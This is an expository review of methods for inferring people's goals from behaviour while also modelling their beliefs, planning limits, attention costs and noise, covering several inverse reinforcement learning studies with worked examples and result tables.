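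Lang and Forré suggest building a broad model from the internal representations of a large AI model. This should work if some linear function can translate those representations into the features that people care about, while also matching what people believe about the behaviour they see. They cite research that extracts recognisable concepts from language models in a similar way, but they haven't tested the proposal on human feedback.

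### When beliefs stay unknown

An observer who can't learn an agent's beliefs may still be able to rule out some of its actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an AI system might do in a new environment if it chooses the best action according to its own world model. They assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and has seen the results of its actions in one environment. They also assume that the system is right about the effects of its actions in that first environment, an assumption they call *grounding*.

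In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover, and 40% of them naturally have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, while treatment 0 works for half of them. The system must then treat people who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if they had good blood pressure, so the system could believe that treatment 1 works for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. Since these ranges overlap, the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

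If 80% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, the ranges would be 80–100% for treatment 1 and 40–60% for treatment 0, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't do better than this kind of comparison, because whenever it fails to rule out an action, some world model consistent with everything he has seen makes that action optimal.

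Rational expectations in a familiar environment therefore don't determine what someone believes about an unfamiliar one. The calculation assumes the agent's goal is known, and an observer who also has to infer the goal can't rule out any more actions than one who knows it.

A range of possible beliefs also gives a range of possible goals. If the observer knows only that the hiker's estimate of her chance of falling is between 1% and 10%, her loss from a fall could be anywhere from 10 to 100. If the real chance is 5%, her loss is at most 1.5 per walk when a machine always sends her along the safe path, but could be 3 when it always sends her along the cliff.

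## Estimating limits on planning and attention together with goals

A person can know every fact about her situation and still not work out what follows. A chess player sees the whole board but can't follow every line of play to its end. An observer who assumes she can will conclude that she didn't want any outcome she failed to foresee.

### A café now or a garden later

A tourist with a map has time to visit either the café next to her, which is worth 3 to her, or a garden four steps away. She picks the café. She may have looked only two steps ahead on the map and missed a garden that would be worth 10 to her, or she may have considered the garden and valued it at less than 3. A machine should tell her about the garden only in the first case.

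The observer can tell these explanations apart by watching her at a crossroads where the garden is only two steps away. If she looks two steps ahead and values the garden at 10, she will go there. If she values it at less than 3, she will still pick the café.

But discounting could also cause a switch. If she plans all the way to the garden with a discount factor of 0.7, a garden worth 10 is worth only $10 \times 0.7^4 \approx 2.4$ from four steps away and $10 \times 0.7^2 = 4.9$ from two. To rule this out, the observer needs another layout, with the garden back at four steps and a bench worth 1 in place of the café.

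| Layout | Looks two steps ahead, garden worth 10 | Looks all the way, garden worth 2 | Looks all the way, garden worth 10, discount factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café here, garden four steps away | Café | Café | Café |
| Café here, garden two steps away | Garden | Café | Garden |
| Bench here, garden four steps away | Bench | Garden | Garden |

Discounting reduces the weight of a distant reward but never to zero, so someone who discounts will still choose a distant garden over a small enough reward nearby. Someone who looks only two steps ahead will choose any positive reward nearby over a garden farther away than that. Once the observer knows how far ahead she looks, he can measure how much she values the garden by placing it two steps away and offering better and better cafés until she chooses one instead.

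All of this assumes that her rewards and her depth of planning stay the same across layouts. With a single layout and no restrictions on the reward function, the observer can't rule out any depth. For example, a person might add up rewards over the next $h$ steps using the smoothed maximum, ignore everything later, pick her next action by Boltzmann rationality, and then plan afresh. If her reward function is the log policy, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$, every state has a value of 0, as it does for the maximum causal entropy planner. Looking further ahead then doesn't change her choices, so she follows $\pi$ whatever $h$ is.

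People may also be limited by how many options they can consider, rather than by how many steps ahead they can look. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find, even though that route is the same length as before. In the tourist's town, if three lanes lead on from every junction, looking four steps ahead means considering 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 places. If the town closes all the lanes except those leading to the garden, only four places are left to consider. A perfect planner wouldn't react to the closures, because the best route is the same length. If the tourist didn't go to the garden before the closures but does now, the number of places was what limited her.

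### Searching, acting and searching again

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build a limit of this kind into an observer's model of a person. They assume that she has one goal from a known list and acts as follows:

1. She draws a random limit on how many states she will examine.
2. She searches for a route to her goal. At each point she is more likely to examine states with a low $c + h$, where $c$ is the cost of getting there and $h$ is a rough guess at the cost of the rest.
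3. When she reaches the limit, she stops searching and carries out the plan as far as it goes.
4. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, she draws a new limit and searches again.

With the settings in their main experiments, she examines about 38 states per search on average.

This planner can fail in ways that random slips don't explain well. In one puzzle, a player collects keys to open doors and reach one of three coloured gems. She uses her first key on the first door between her and the blue gem, without realising that she needs the two keys at the bottom of the maze, and gets stuck. The observer can infer from this failure that she wanted the blue gem.

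The observer's algorithm keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each new action, it extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the action, and drops the unlikely ones. It also creates new guesses by replanning from around the point where an old guess went wrong. The observer therefore does not have to compute a complete policy for every goal, which standard Bayesian IRL requires.

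Three quarters of the way through each record in the gem puzzle, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann planner did so 33% of the time, which is chance for three gems, because it couldn't finish its planning calculations. A version of Bayesian IRL that was given in advance the states the player would visit ranked the true goal first 80% of the time, so most of the algorithm's advantage over ordinary Bayesian IRL came from needing less computation. But the algorithm gave the true goal a higher probability, 0.61 against 0.42 for the version given the states.

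Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew the true goals, so they could check the inferred goals directly, rather than only checking how well the model predicted actions. The algorithm also did well with five real people, ranking the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in a puzzle where the goal was to spell a word with blocks. However, it only had to choose among three gems or five words. These lists leave out most of what makes goals hard to identify, such as how much someone would give up for the garden.

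The algorithm also didn't learn how persistent the person was, or how she guessed the remaining distance to a goal. It inferred her partial plans, but the researchers set the parameters used to generate them. In the word puzzle, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated players had a cruder way of guessing that distance than the one built into the algorithm. Part of that drop may be because such players are erratic.

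Later work removes the short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines limited search with Boltzmann choice and proposes goals as the evidence comes in. For example, if someone puts an "i" on top of an "n", the algorithm might propose that she is spelling "pink".

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a goal as a short computer program, such as one for putting the utensils in a pot upright in order of size. A model trained on images and text proposes programs, and a robot's planning system scores how sensible the demonstrations would be if each program were right. The scores guide the next round of proposals. Success in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than with methods that lacked this scoring step. Success with new objects and layouts is better evidence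 about goals than predicting more actions in the same scene. But many programs fit any one demonstration, so the inferred goal also depends on which programs the method treats as plausible beforehand.

### A budget for thinking

Jacob and colleagues estimate the limit itself. Let $b$ be a person's budget, for example the number of steps she looks ahead, and let $p_i(b)$ be the probability that person $i$ uses budget $b$ on a given decision. Their method looks for the reward function $R$ and the probabilities $p_i$ that maximise

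$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, b),$$

where the middle sum covers the actions of person $i$. Everyone shares the reward function, and only the budgets differ.

Trying every budget would normally mean running the planner once for each. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planners that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point, so one run with the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

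The first test of the method used simulated people in mazes with five exits, each worth an unknown amount. The simulated people looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and judged the places they could reach by a formula known to the observer. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It also predicted 44% of new actions correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model that fitted a noise level instead, and 16% for a model that assumed everyone looked 20 steps ahead.

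Since the budgets were right, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. Some errors must also have come from chance, because the simulated people acted partly at random and even a perfect model couldn't have predicted all their actions. Jacob and colleagues don't report how close the estimated rewards were to the true ones. If their explanation is at least partly right, a method can learn how far people look ahead and still misjudge what they want, even when its assumptions about the planner are exactly correct.

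They then studied a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A simple speaker uses the colour's ordinary name. A more sophisticated one considers how the listener might misunderstand, and the budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning. By the method's estimates, the least successful players used ordinary names only, while better players sometimes reasoned about the listener. Including this reasoning in the model barely affected prediction. A model without it identified the speaker's target 83.3% of the time, and the models with fitted budgets did so between 82.7% and 84.0% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one of these accounts of the players' thinking to another.

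In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examines. Inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and in games with more time per move. The link with time is good evidence that the budget measures something like thought, because extra time lets a player think more without changing her wish to win. But the chess model didn't infer goals and budgets together. The researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, learned from about 6 million moves how good each position was, and then fitted the budgets. The model predicted 44.2% of moves correctly with the fitted budgets, compared with 43.6% with one fixed budget for everyone.

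### Ten steps on Google Maps

The IRL system behind Google Maps routes also has a planning horizon, although its purpose is different. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the algorithm, which repeats these steps for each recorded trip:

1. Use the current rewards to find the best route to the destination from every road segment.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, apply the smoothed Bellman equation $H$ times. This gives the probability of each turn.
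3. Simulate a driver who chooses turns with these probabilities for $H$ steps and then follows the best route.
4. Raise the reward of segments that real drivers use more than the simulated one, and lower the reward of segments they use less.

The simulated driver always takes the best route when the horizon $H$ is 0. She is a Boltzmann planner when $H = 1$ and the maximum causal entropy planner when $H$ is unlimited. A horizon of ten gave the most accurate routes and took much less time to train than an unlimited one. The researchers suggest that drivers may consider every path within some horizon and approximate beyond it.

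However, the algorithm is a poor model of such a driver because it finds the exact best route beyond the horizon. A tourist who planned this way would know about the garden even with $H = 0$. The horizon limits how far ahead the model allows for random choices, not what the driver can foresee.

Most of the improvement in prediction came from the reward function rather than the new planner. In tests on nine cities, the system predicted 50.3% of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for the maximum causal entropy planner with the same kind of reward function. Replacing that reward function with a simple weighted sum of road features, while keeping the new planner, reduced accuracy to 45.5%.

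The richer reward function also learned some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This improved the routes, but only by cancelling out the mistake in the map. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards of this kind.

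### Foresight that depends on the situation

A person may look further ahead on an empty road than when a car is bearing down on her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents SC-AIRL, a method meant to learn such changes along with her rewards. SC-AIRL modifies the adversarial IRL of Fu and colleagues, in which a classifier learns to tell a person's actions from a simulated agent's. The classifier contains the reward function, and the agent learns to earn that reward, which makes its actions harder to tell from the person's.

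SC-AIRL uses several agents for each person, which share one reward function $r$ but have different depths $h$. The agent with depth $h$ learns from the rewards of its next $h$ steps, together with a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the value of everything later. When this training ends, the researchers freeze the agents' policies $\pi^h$ and train a *router*, another network that gives each depth a probability $p(h \mid s)$ in each state. The model of the person is the mixture

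$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s).$$

They applied this to two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed busy roads on foot within 30 seconds, with planning depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway, with depths of 12 to 24 steps, or about 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's action in episodes not used for training.

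| Method | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| SC-AIRL with a single depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| SC-AIRL with depth probabilities fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL predicted best among the methods that learn a reward function, but directly copying the person predicted better in both games. In the overtaking game, people did nothing in about 79% of the held-out time steps, so always guessing "nothing" would also have beaten SC-AIRL.

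Much of the gain over standard adversarial IRL doesn't depend on matching depth to the situation. In one overtaking run, the router raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.0%, and mixing the agents in equal proportions everywhere achieved two thirds of that gain, reaching 68.8%.

Kim and colleagues note that with perfect critics, the training signal would be the same on average at every depth. The depths differ in practice because the critics make errors, and an agent with a smaller depth relies on its critic more. An agent with a depth of 2 and an accurate critic would go to the garden.

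#### What the links with anxiety and impulsivity can validate

To check that the inferred depths were meaningful, Kim and colleagues compared them with questionnaire responses. In the crossing game, people whose depth varied more between situations tended to be less anxious, with a correlation of −0.30 ($p = 0.033$). The correlation weakened to −0.23 ($p = 0.108$) after they controlled for people's scores in the game.

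They then simulated each participant using that person's average mix of depths in every situation. The router still found varying depths in the simulated behaviour, and these correlated with anxiety at −0.24. The link with anxiety may therefore come from people's average depths rather than from how depth changes between situations.

The other comparison was with impulsivity. In the overtaking game, more impulsive people shifted further towards the deeper agents when a car was close ahead. The correlation was 0.29 ($p = 0.048$), or 0.42 ($p = 0.003$) after controlling for score. In the crossing game they shifted towards the shallower agents, but this result wasn't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues interpret this as impulsive people making whatever shift most people make in that game, only more strongly. The measure of these shifts is unstable in the overtaking game, where a person's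 shifts correlated at only about 0.2 between training runs.

Correlations like these can show that the depth measure picks up something real about a person, but they can't show that it measures foresight, since someone who acts more erratically near cars could produce a similar shift. They also don't test the reward function. Kim and colleagues propose a better check on depth, which is to put the same person under time pressure and see whether her inferred depth falls. If her inferred rewards stayed the same while it fell, that would be evidence for the rewards as well.

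Kim and colleagues' direct evidence about rewards is that SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL produced similar ones, with average correlations of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game, but the two methods are related and could both be wrong in the same way. They also trained the agents partly on the games' own final rewards, such as a penalty for a collision, so the learned reward function doesn't fully describe what the agents pursue. They say they don't treat it as an identifiable true reward or use it in environments that work differently.

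#### Why separate training worked better

Kim and colleagues also tried training the router together with the rewards and the agents. With one type of router, this version predicted 72.6% of actions in the crossing game, compared with 76.8% when they trained the router afterwards. Both figures are higher than those in the table because they include episodes used in training. The difference was almost the same with a second type of router.

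Their explanation is that in joint training the router affects the classifier, which provides the signal the agents learn from. Whenever the router changes, the agents have to adapt to a new signal, and then the router has to adapt to the changed agents. Training the router last avoids this. They didn't test this explanation separately or tune the joint version, which was slightly better at matching how often people got across.

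Separate training makes learning more stable but worsens the inference about goals. SC-AIRL learns the rewards as if the person used every planning depth equally often in every situation. If the router later learns that the person nearly always looks two steps ahead, the rewards don't change. An observer who did the same would decide how much the tourist values the garden before finding out whether she had considered it.

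### When attention has a price

A shopper buys a sugary cereal every week. She may not mind sugar, or she may mind it but not enough to read the small print. If the manufacturer prints the sugar content in large type on the front and she switches to another brand, she probably minded. If she doesn't switch, she may not mind, or she may still not be reading the label.

Economists call a planner *rationally inattentive* if it weighs the benefit of learning something against the effort. Unlike a planner with a fixed depth or budget, a rationally inattentive tourist might study the map more carefully when more is at stake, such as when the only alternative is a bench. She would then go to the garden in the bench layout, and an observer who assumed a fixed depth would wrongly conclude that she had been looking all the way from the start.

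Economists have also developed tests of whether *any* utility function, their term for a reward function, can explain a person's choices. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies these tests to radar systems that adapt to their targets, but they come from the study of shoppers. Suppose a shopper faces a list of prices $p_k$ on day $k$ and buys quantities $x_k$. By a theorem of the economist Afriat, her purchases fit some utility function that rises with more of any good exactly when there are numbers $u_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$ such that, for every pair of days $k$ and $l$,

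$$u_l - u_k \le \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x_l - x_k).$$

Here $u_k$ is the utility of what she bought on day $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the utility of an extra pound to her that day. If what she bought on day $l$ would have cost less on day $k$ than what she bought that day, it must be worth less to her, because otherwise she would have bought it and spent the change.

Some shoppers fail the test. For example, on Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper buys two pears for £4 when she could have bought two apples for £2. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples for £4. Monday's choice implies that she prefers two pears to two apples, and Tuesday's implies the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply because the test assumes a planner that always gets the most utility it can afford.

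When a shopper passes the test, the inequalities give the observer a set of utility functions. These functions are only *ordinal*, meaning they rank her options without measuring how much better one is than another, since any transformation that preserves the ranking fits equally well. Krishnamurthy therefore argues against picking a single best estimate and recommends using the whole set to predict what the shopper will do next.

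Perhaps the shopper who failed just didn't look at the prices. Krishnamurthy also considers agents that choose how accurately to observe their surroundings, and in that case the observer has to infer a cost of attention along with the utilities. The reasoning is much the same. Suppose a person sees a picture full of red and blue dots and has to say which colour is more common, with each equally likely. For a prize of 1 she is right 73% of the time, and for a prize of 2 she is right 88% of the time. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be what her attention costs her in the two cases. She could have paid the higher level of attention for the smaller prize, or the lower level for the larger prize, but she did neither, so

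$$0.73 - C_1 \ge 0.88 - C_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times 0.88 - C_2 \ge 2 \times 0.73 - C_1.$$

Together these give

$$0.15 \le C_2 - C_1 \le 0.30.$$

If she had been less accurate for the larger prize, no costs could have satisfied both inequalities, so the model is testable. But even when the model fits, it doesn't fully determine the costs. Adding the same amount to both leaves the inequalities satisfied. The extra cost of the higher level of attention is identified only to within a range, although more prizes between 1 and 2 would narrow it. The observer has also assumed what the prizes are worth to her. If they are worth ten times as much, her attention costs are ten times as large too.

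Outside an experiment, nobody tells the observer the size of the prize. A model in which the person cares about nothing, and every level of attention she uses has the same cost, might then fit the data as well as any other. This model adds a constant cost of attention to the constant reward function that Ng and Russell noticed.

A model may predict her answers perfectly and still misrepresent why she makes mistakes. A common assumption is that attention reduces utility by $\kappa$ times the Shannon information it provides. In the dot experiment, the log odds of a right answer are then the prize divided by $\kappa$, so $\kappa = 1$ gives exactly 73% and 88%. A Boltzmann planner with $\beta = 1$, who sees the right answer at a glance but sometimes presses the wrong button, would produce the same figures.

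The experimenter can tell them apart by making red the right answer 80% of the time and telling the person so. With a prize of 1, the inattentive person can now be right 80% of the time without looking at the dots, and being more accurate isn't worth the effort. She therefore always answers "red" and is wrong whenever there are more blue dots. The Boltzmann planner is still right 73% of the time, whether there are more red dots or more blue ones. An observer who assumed that all mistakes are random slips would conclude that the inattentive person likes saying "red".

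## Learning the whole planner with a neural network

Most methods for estimating a person's planner start from a list of possible flaws, such as short-sightedness or false beliefs. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from behaviour with a neural network, without such a list. Their experiment used small simulated worlds, and later work has improved on its results. It is still the most direct test of learning goals and planner together.

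### A planner with adjustable weights

Shah and colleagues' planner was a *value iteration network*, which Tamar and colleagues designed in 2016 to copy the structure of a standard planning algorithm.

That algorithm, value iteration, starts by giving every state a value of 0 and then improves the values in rounds. In a grid, each round calculates

$$Q_a(x) = r(x) + \sum_d W_a(d)\, V(x+d)$$

for every square $x$ and action $a$, and then sets $V(x)$ to the largest $Q_a(x)$. Here $x+d$ is a square next to $x$, and the weight $W_a(d)$ is the discount factor times the probability that action $a$ leads there. The first round gives each square only its own reward, and each later round carries that reward one step further. A garden four steps away therefore first affects the value of the square where the tourist is standing in the fifth round.

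A value iteration network learns how much weight to give the value of each neighboring square. Suppose a step north succeeds 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.95. The correct weights are then 0.76 for the square to the north and 0.095 for the square on each side. A network with weights of 0.9 and 0.025 would plan like someone who overestimates how often her steps succeed.

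The network in this experiment ran for ten rounds, so rewards much more than ten steps away had little or no effect on its plans. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he thought this was too few rounds to reproduce optimal planning exactly.

Training adjusts numbers a little at a time so that the network's policies move closer to the demonstrator's. If $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_i$ is the demonstrator's policy in world $w_i$, training reduces

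$$-\sum_i \sum_{s,a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \log f_\theta(w_i, r_i)(a \mid s).$$

The same procedure can adjust the network's weights, the rewards, or both, which gives three operations:

| Operation | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Train the planner | The rewards | The network's weights |
| Train the rewards | The network's weights | The rewards |
| Train jointly | Neither | Both |

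### What the observer has to assume

The method assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same way", because a single planner can always contain a separate rule for every environment. The researchers instead used one network for all the environments and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

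Assuming that the planner is the same in every environment isn't enough to identify the goals, because the negated planner is also the same in every environment. The observer therefore needs a further assumption, and Shah and colleagues tried two.

One is that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. The algorithm then has two steps:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
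2. Freeze the network's weights and train the rewards for the remaining tasks.

It is hard to know exactly how much a real person wants something, even in an experiment. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one. This works only if people weigh probabilities correctly, so it could fail for someone with a bias about probabilities.

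The other assumption is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This algorithm doesn't need any known rewards from the demonstrator:

1. Generate random worlds and reward functions, and calculate the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the planner to imitate these optimal policies.
3. Freeze the weights and train the rewards to fit the demonstrator's policies.
4. Starting from these weights and rewards, train both jointly.

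Training in the last step tends to find a solution near where it began, but nothing forces the planner to stay close to optimal. This assumption is looser than an explicit limit on how much reward the demonstrator can lose through her mistakes. Filan pointed out that its strength depends on details like how long the training lasts, and suggested penalising weights that move away from the optimal planner's. Shah agreed that this would probably be better and said that starting from an optimal planner was the first idea he had tried.

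### How much reward the methods recovered

The researchers generated random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares with rewards or penalties. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose actions by Boltzmann rationality, using its own biased values.

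The observer received 8,000 policies from a demonstrator. The known-reward algorithm used 7,000 of these to train the planner and inferred rewards for the other 1,000. The algorithm that started from an optimal planner first trained on 7,000 additional simulated optimal policies, then inferred rewards for all 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies. The researchers repeated everything with ten random seeds.

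They scored an inferred reward function by giving it to an optimal planner and measuring the true reward the resulting policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the single best square, so it could miss large errors in how much the demonstrator values one square compared with another.

For comparison, they also trained the same kind of network to imitate a fixed planner, either optimal or Boltzmann, and used that network to infer rewards. The table gives the average scores.

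| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Train jointly, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assume an optimal planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Train jointly, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

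Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they learned systematic biases. When the demonstrators had no noise, assuming an optimal planner worked about as well as learning, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square reveals its location. An observer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy could have picked the better fixed assumption each time and averaged 85.7%, almost as much as joint training. Most of joint training's gain could therefore have come from learning how noisy the demonstrator was.

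The clearest evidence that the observer can learn a bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the observer recovered 98.5% of the reward for the naive discounter and 98.8% for the sophisticated one. When it assumed a Boltzmann planner instead, it recovered 77.3% and 74.5%. Joint training did no better overall, with 75.8% and 77.0%.

For the other ten demonstrators, the known-reward method averaged 87.7%, no better than joint training's 88.4%. This surprised Shah, who had expected known rewards to help much more because they avoid the impossibility result. One possible reason is that the known-reward method had to learn to plan from scratch, while joint training began with a planner that was already good.

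### The best predictions came with worthless rewards

Joint training without the optimal start recovered 2.6% of the available reward, about what Shah would expect from random reward functions, because the rewards in these grids were roughly symmetric around zero. The paper gives the same result, 2.6% with a margin of 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators. Identical results would be unlikely if the inferred rewards depended on the demonstrator, so they may reflect some default behaviour or a mistake in the table. A version that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards, also without the optimal start, averaged −3.9%, with different scores for different demonstrators, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the 2.6% figure.

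The researchers also tested how well each planner-reward pair predicted the demonstrator's actions after they moved the walls and left the rewards where they were. The results for the optimal demonstrator were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Train jointly, without an optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Train jointly, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
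| Learn the planner from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assume an optimal planner, using exact planning | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Joint training without the optimal start made the most accurate predictions for all twelve demonstrators but recovered almost no reward. The method that recovered nearly all of the reward had the least accurate predictions, barely better than guessing among the five possible actions. An observer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen one whose rewards were useless.

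A planner and reward learned together can predict behaviour in a new maze even if the reward misstates the person's goals. Suppose the network learns to treat a high number in a square as a sign that the person wants to reach the square to its left. If training also puts every reward one square too far to the right, the pair predicts her behaviour perfectly, wherever the walls are. An optimal planner given the same numbers goes to the wrong square. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for any such encoding, and training favours the ordinary one, with the reward in the square she wants to reach, only if the network starts out using it.

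A test of inferred goals therefore has to separate the reward function from the planner it was learned with. Changing the walls is not enough if the learned planner also makes the predictions. The researchers separated the two by giving the learned reward function to an optimal planner, but they could interpret the result only because they knew the true rewards.

### Did approximate planning cancel the benefit?

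Shah and colleagues concluded that they gained much less from learning a planner than they lost by using a neural network that plans only approximately. On the optimal demonstrator, exact planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, while learning from known rewards recovered 86.9%. The paper's text gives 86.2% for joint training from an optimal start, but its table lists that figure under the version that alternates between planner and rewards, and lists 88.5% for joint training. The gap between exact planning and joint training is therefore slightly smaller than in the text.

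The results for the other demonstrators don't support such a general conclusion. Exact planning averaged 95.8% on the six demonstrators without noise but 48.1% on the six noisy ones. Its overall average of 71.9% was lower than the averages for both learning methods and for assuming a Boltzmann planner with the approximate network. For the noisy demonstrator with no other bias, exact planning recovered 8.7%.

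Exact planning failed on the same demonstrators as the network trained to imitate an optimal planner, which suggests that both made the same wrong assumption about how the person plans. A better planning algorithm can't make up for that assumption when it is badly wrong. Replacing the network with exact planning gained about nine points when the demonstrator had no noise, but less than one point when she was noisy.

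The paper does not include a comparison with an exact Boltzmann planner that has the right amount of noise. Learning from known rewards beat the approximate Boltzmann network by about eight points on noisy demonstrators. If exact planning improved the Boltzmann results by nine points on these demonstrators too, it would cancel that advantage, and the researchers' conclusion would be about right for an observer who knew how noisy the person was. Shah told Filan that anyone who assumed Boltzmann rationality could use exact planning and do better than the network in the experiment.

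### Learning rewards without learning a planner

An observer with enough tasks where the rewards are known may not need a model of the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer a person's rewards directly from her behaviour. They reran Shah and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 policies for training, 2,000 for checking progress and 1,000 for testing. For every demonstrator, the direct method recovered nearly all the reward and did at least as well as learning the planner from known rewards. They suggest that learning a planner and then working backwards through it had limited performance.

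The direct method can learn from behaviour that looks like failure. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled the mirror image of the place it was supposed to reach. The researchers then trained a new arm on the inferred rewards and measured how much closer it got, on a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal. It scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for an arm trained on the true rewards. Arms trained with standard imitation methods ended up farther from the goal than they started.

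This took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the score fell to 0.50. When the labels didn't cover all the states an arm might visit, the arm sometimes went to states where the inferred reward was too high.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward function approaches the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the probabilities come from the training tasks. The proof assumes that people in the new tasks have the same mix of goals and planners as those in the training tasks.

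The inferred reward depends on how often each goal appears in the training tasks. In the two-bus example, wanting to be at the library and liking red buses both lead the student to take the red bus 73% of the time. If researchers assign the library goal in nine out of ten training tasks and the red-bus goal in the rest, the method will infer a reward function that is 90% library and 10% red bus for every student who behaves this way, even in a city where most of them just like red buses.

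### People who keep making the same mistake

Under Boltzmann rationality, each mistake is random and independent of earlier ones. Suppose a commuter takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. An observer who knows she wants the shortest route and assumes Boltzmann rationality will still predict B for the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose that people choose a whole policy at random instead of choosing each action separately. The probability of a policy $\pi$ is

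$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward the policy earns on average. Better policies are more likely, but a person who happens to have a worse one keeps following it. They also give extra weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. After four days, the observer expects the commuter to take route A again.

Calculating this distribution exactly is impractical because there are so many policies. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a neural network that produces a different policy for each random input, and they reward it for producing varied policies that score well on the task. They then simulate thousands of episodes with these policies and train a second network to predict each action from the ones before it. This method needs no human data, but it does require knowing the person's reward function.

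They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as behavioural cloning, which had learned from other recordings of people in the same kitchens. The new model also adapted to each player within an episode of under three minutes.

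Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour even when the rewards are known, it can't recover the right rewards from behaviour. The exact planner in Shah and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample because it predicted actions very badly but recovered 98.1% of the optimal demonstrator's reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave this to future work.

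It would probably make an observer less overconfident. Suppose he thinks the commuter is equally likely to prefer A or B, by 1 in either case, and she takes A four times. If each day is a separate Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$, the odds that she prefers A are $e^4$ to 1, or about 98%. If she settled on one route at the start, with odds of $e$ to 1 in favour of the better one, he should be only 73% sure, because the later days repeat her first choice and add no evidence about her preference.

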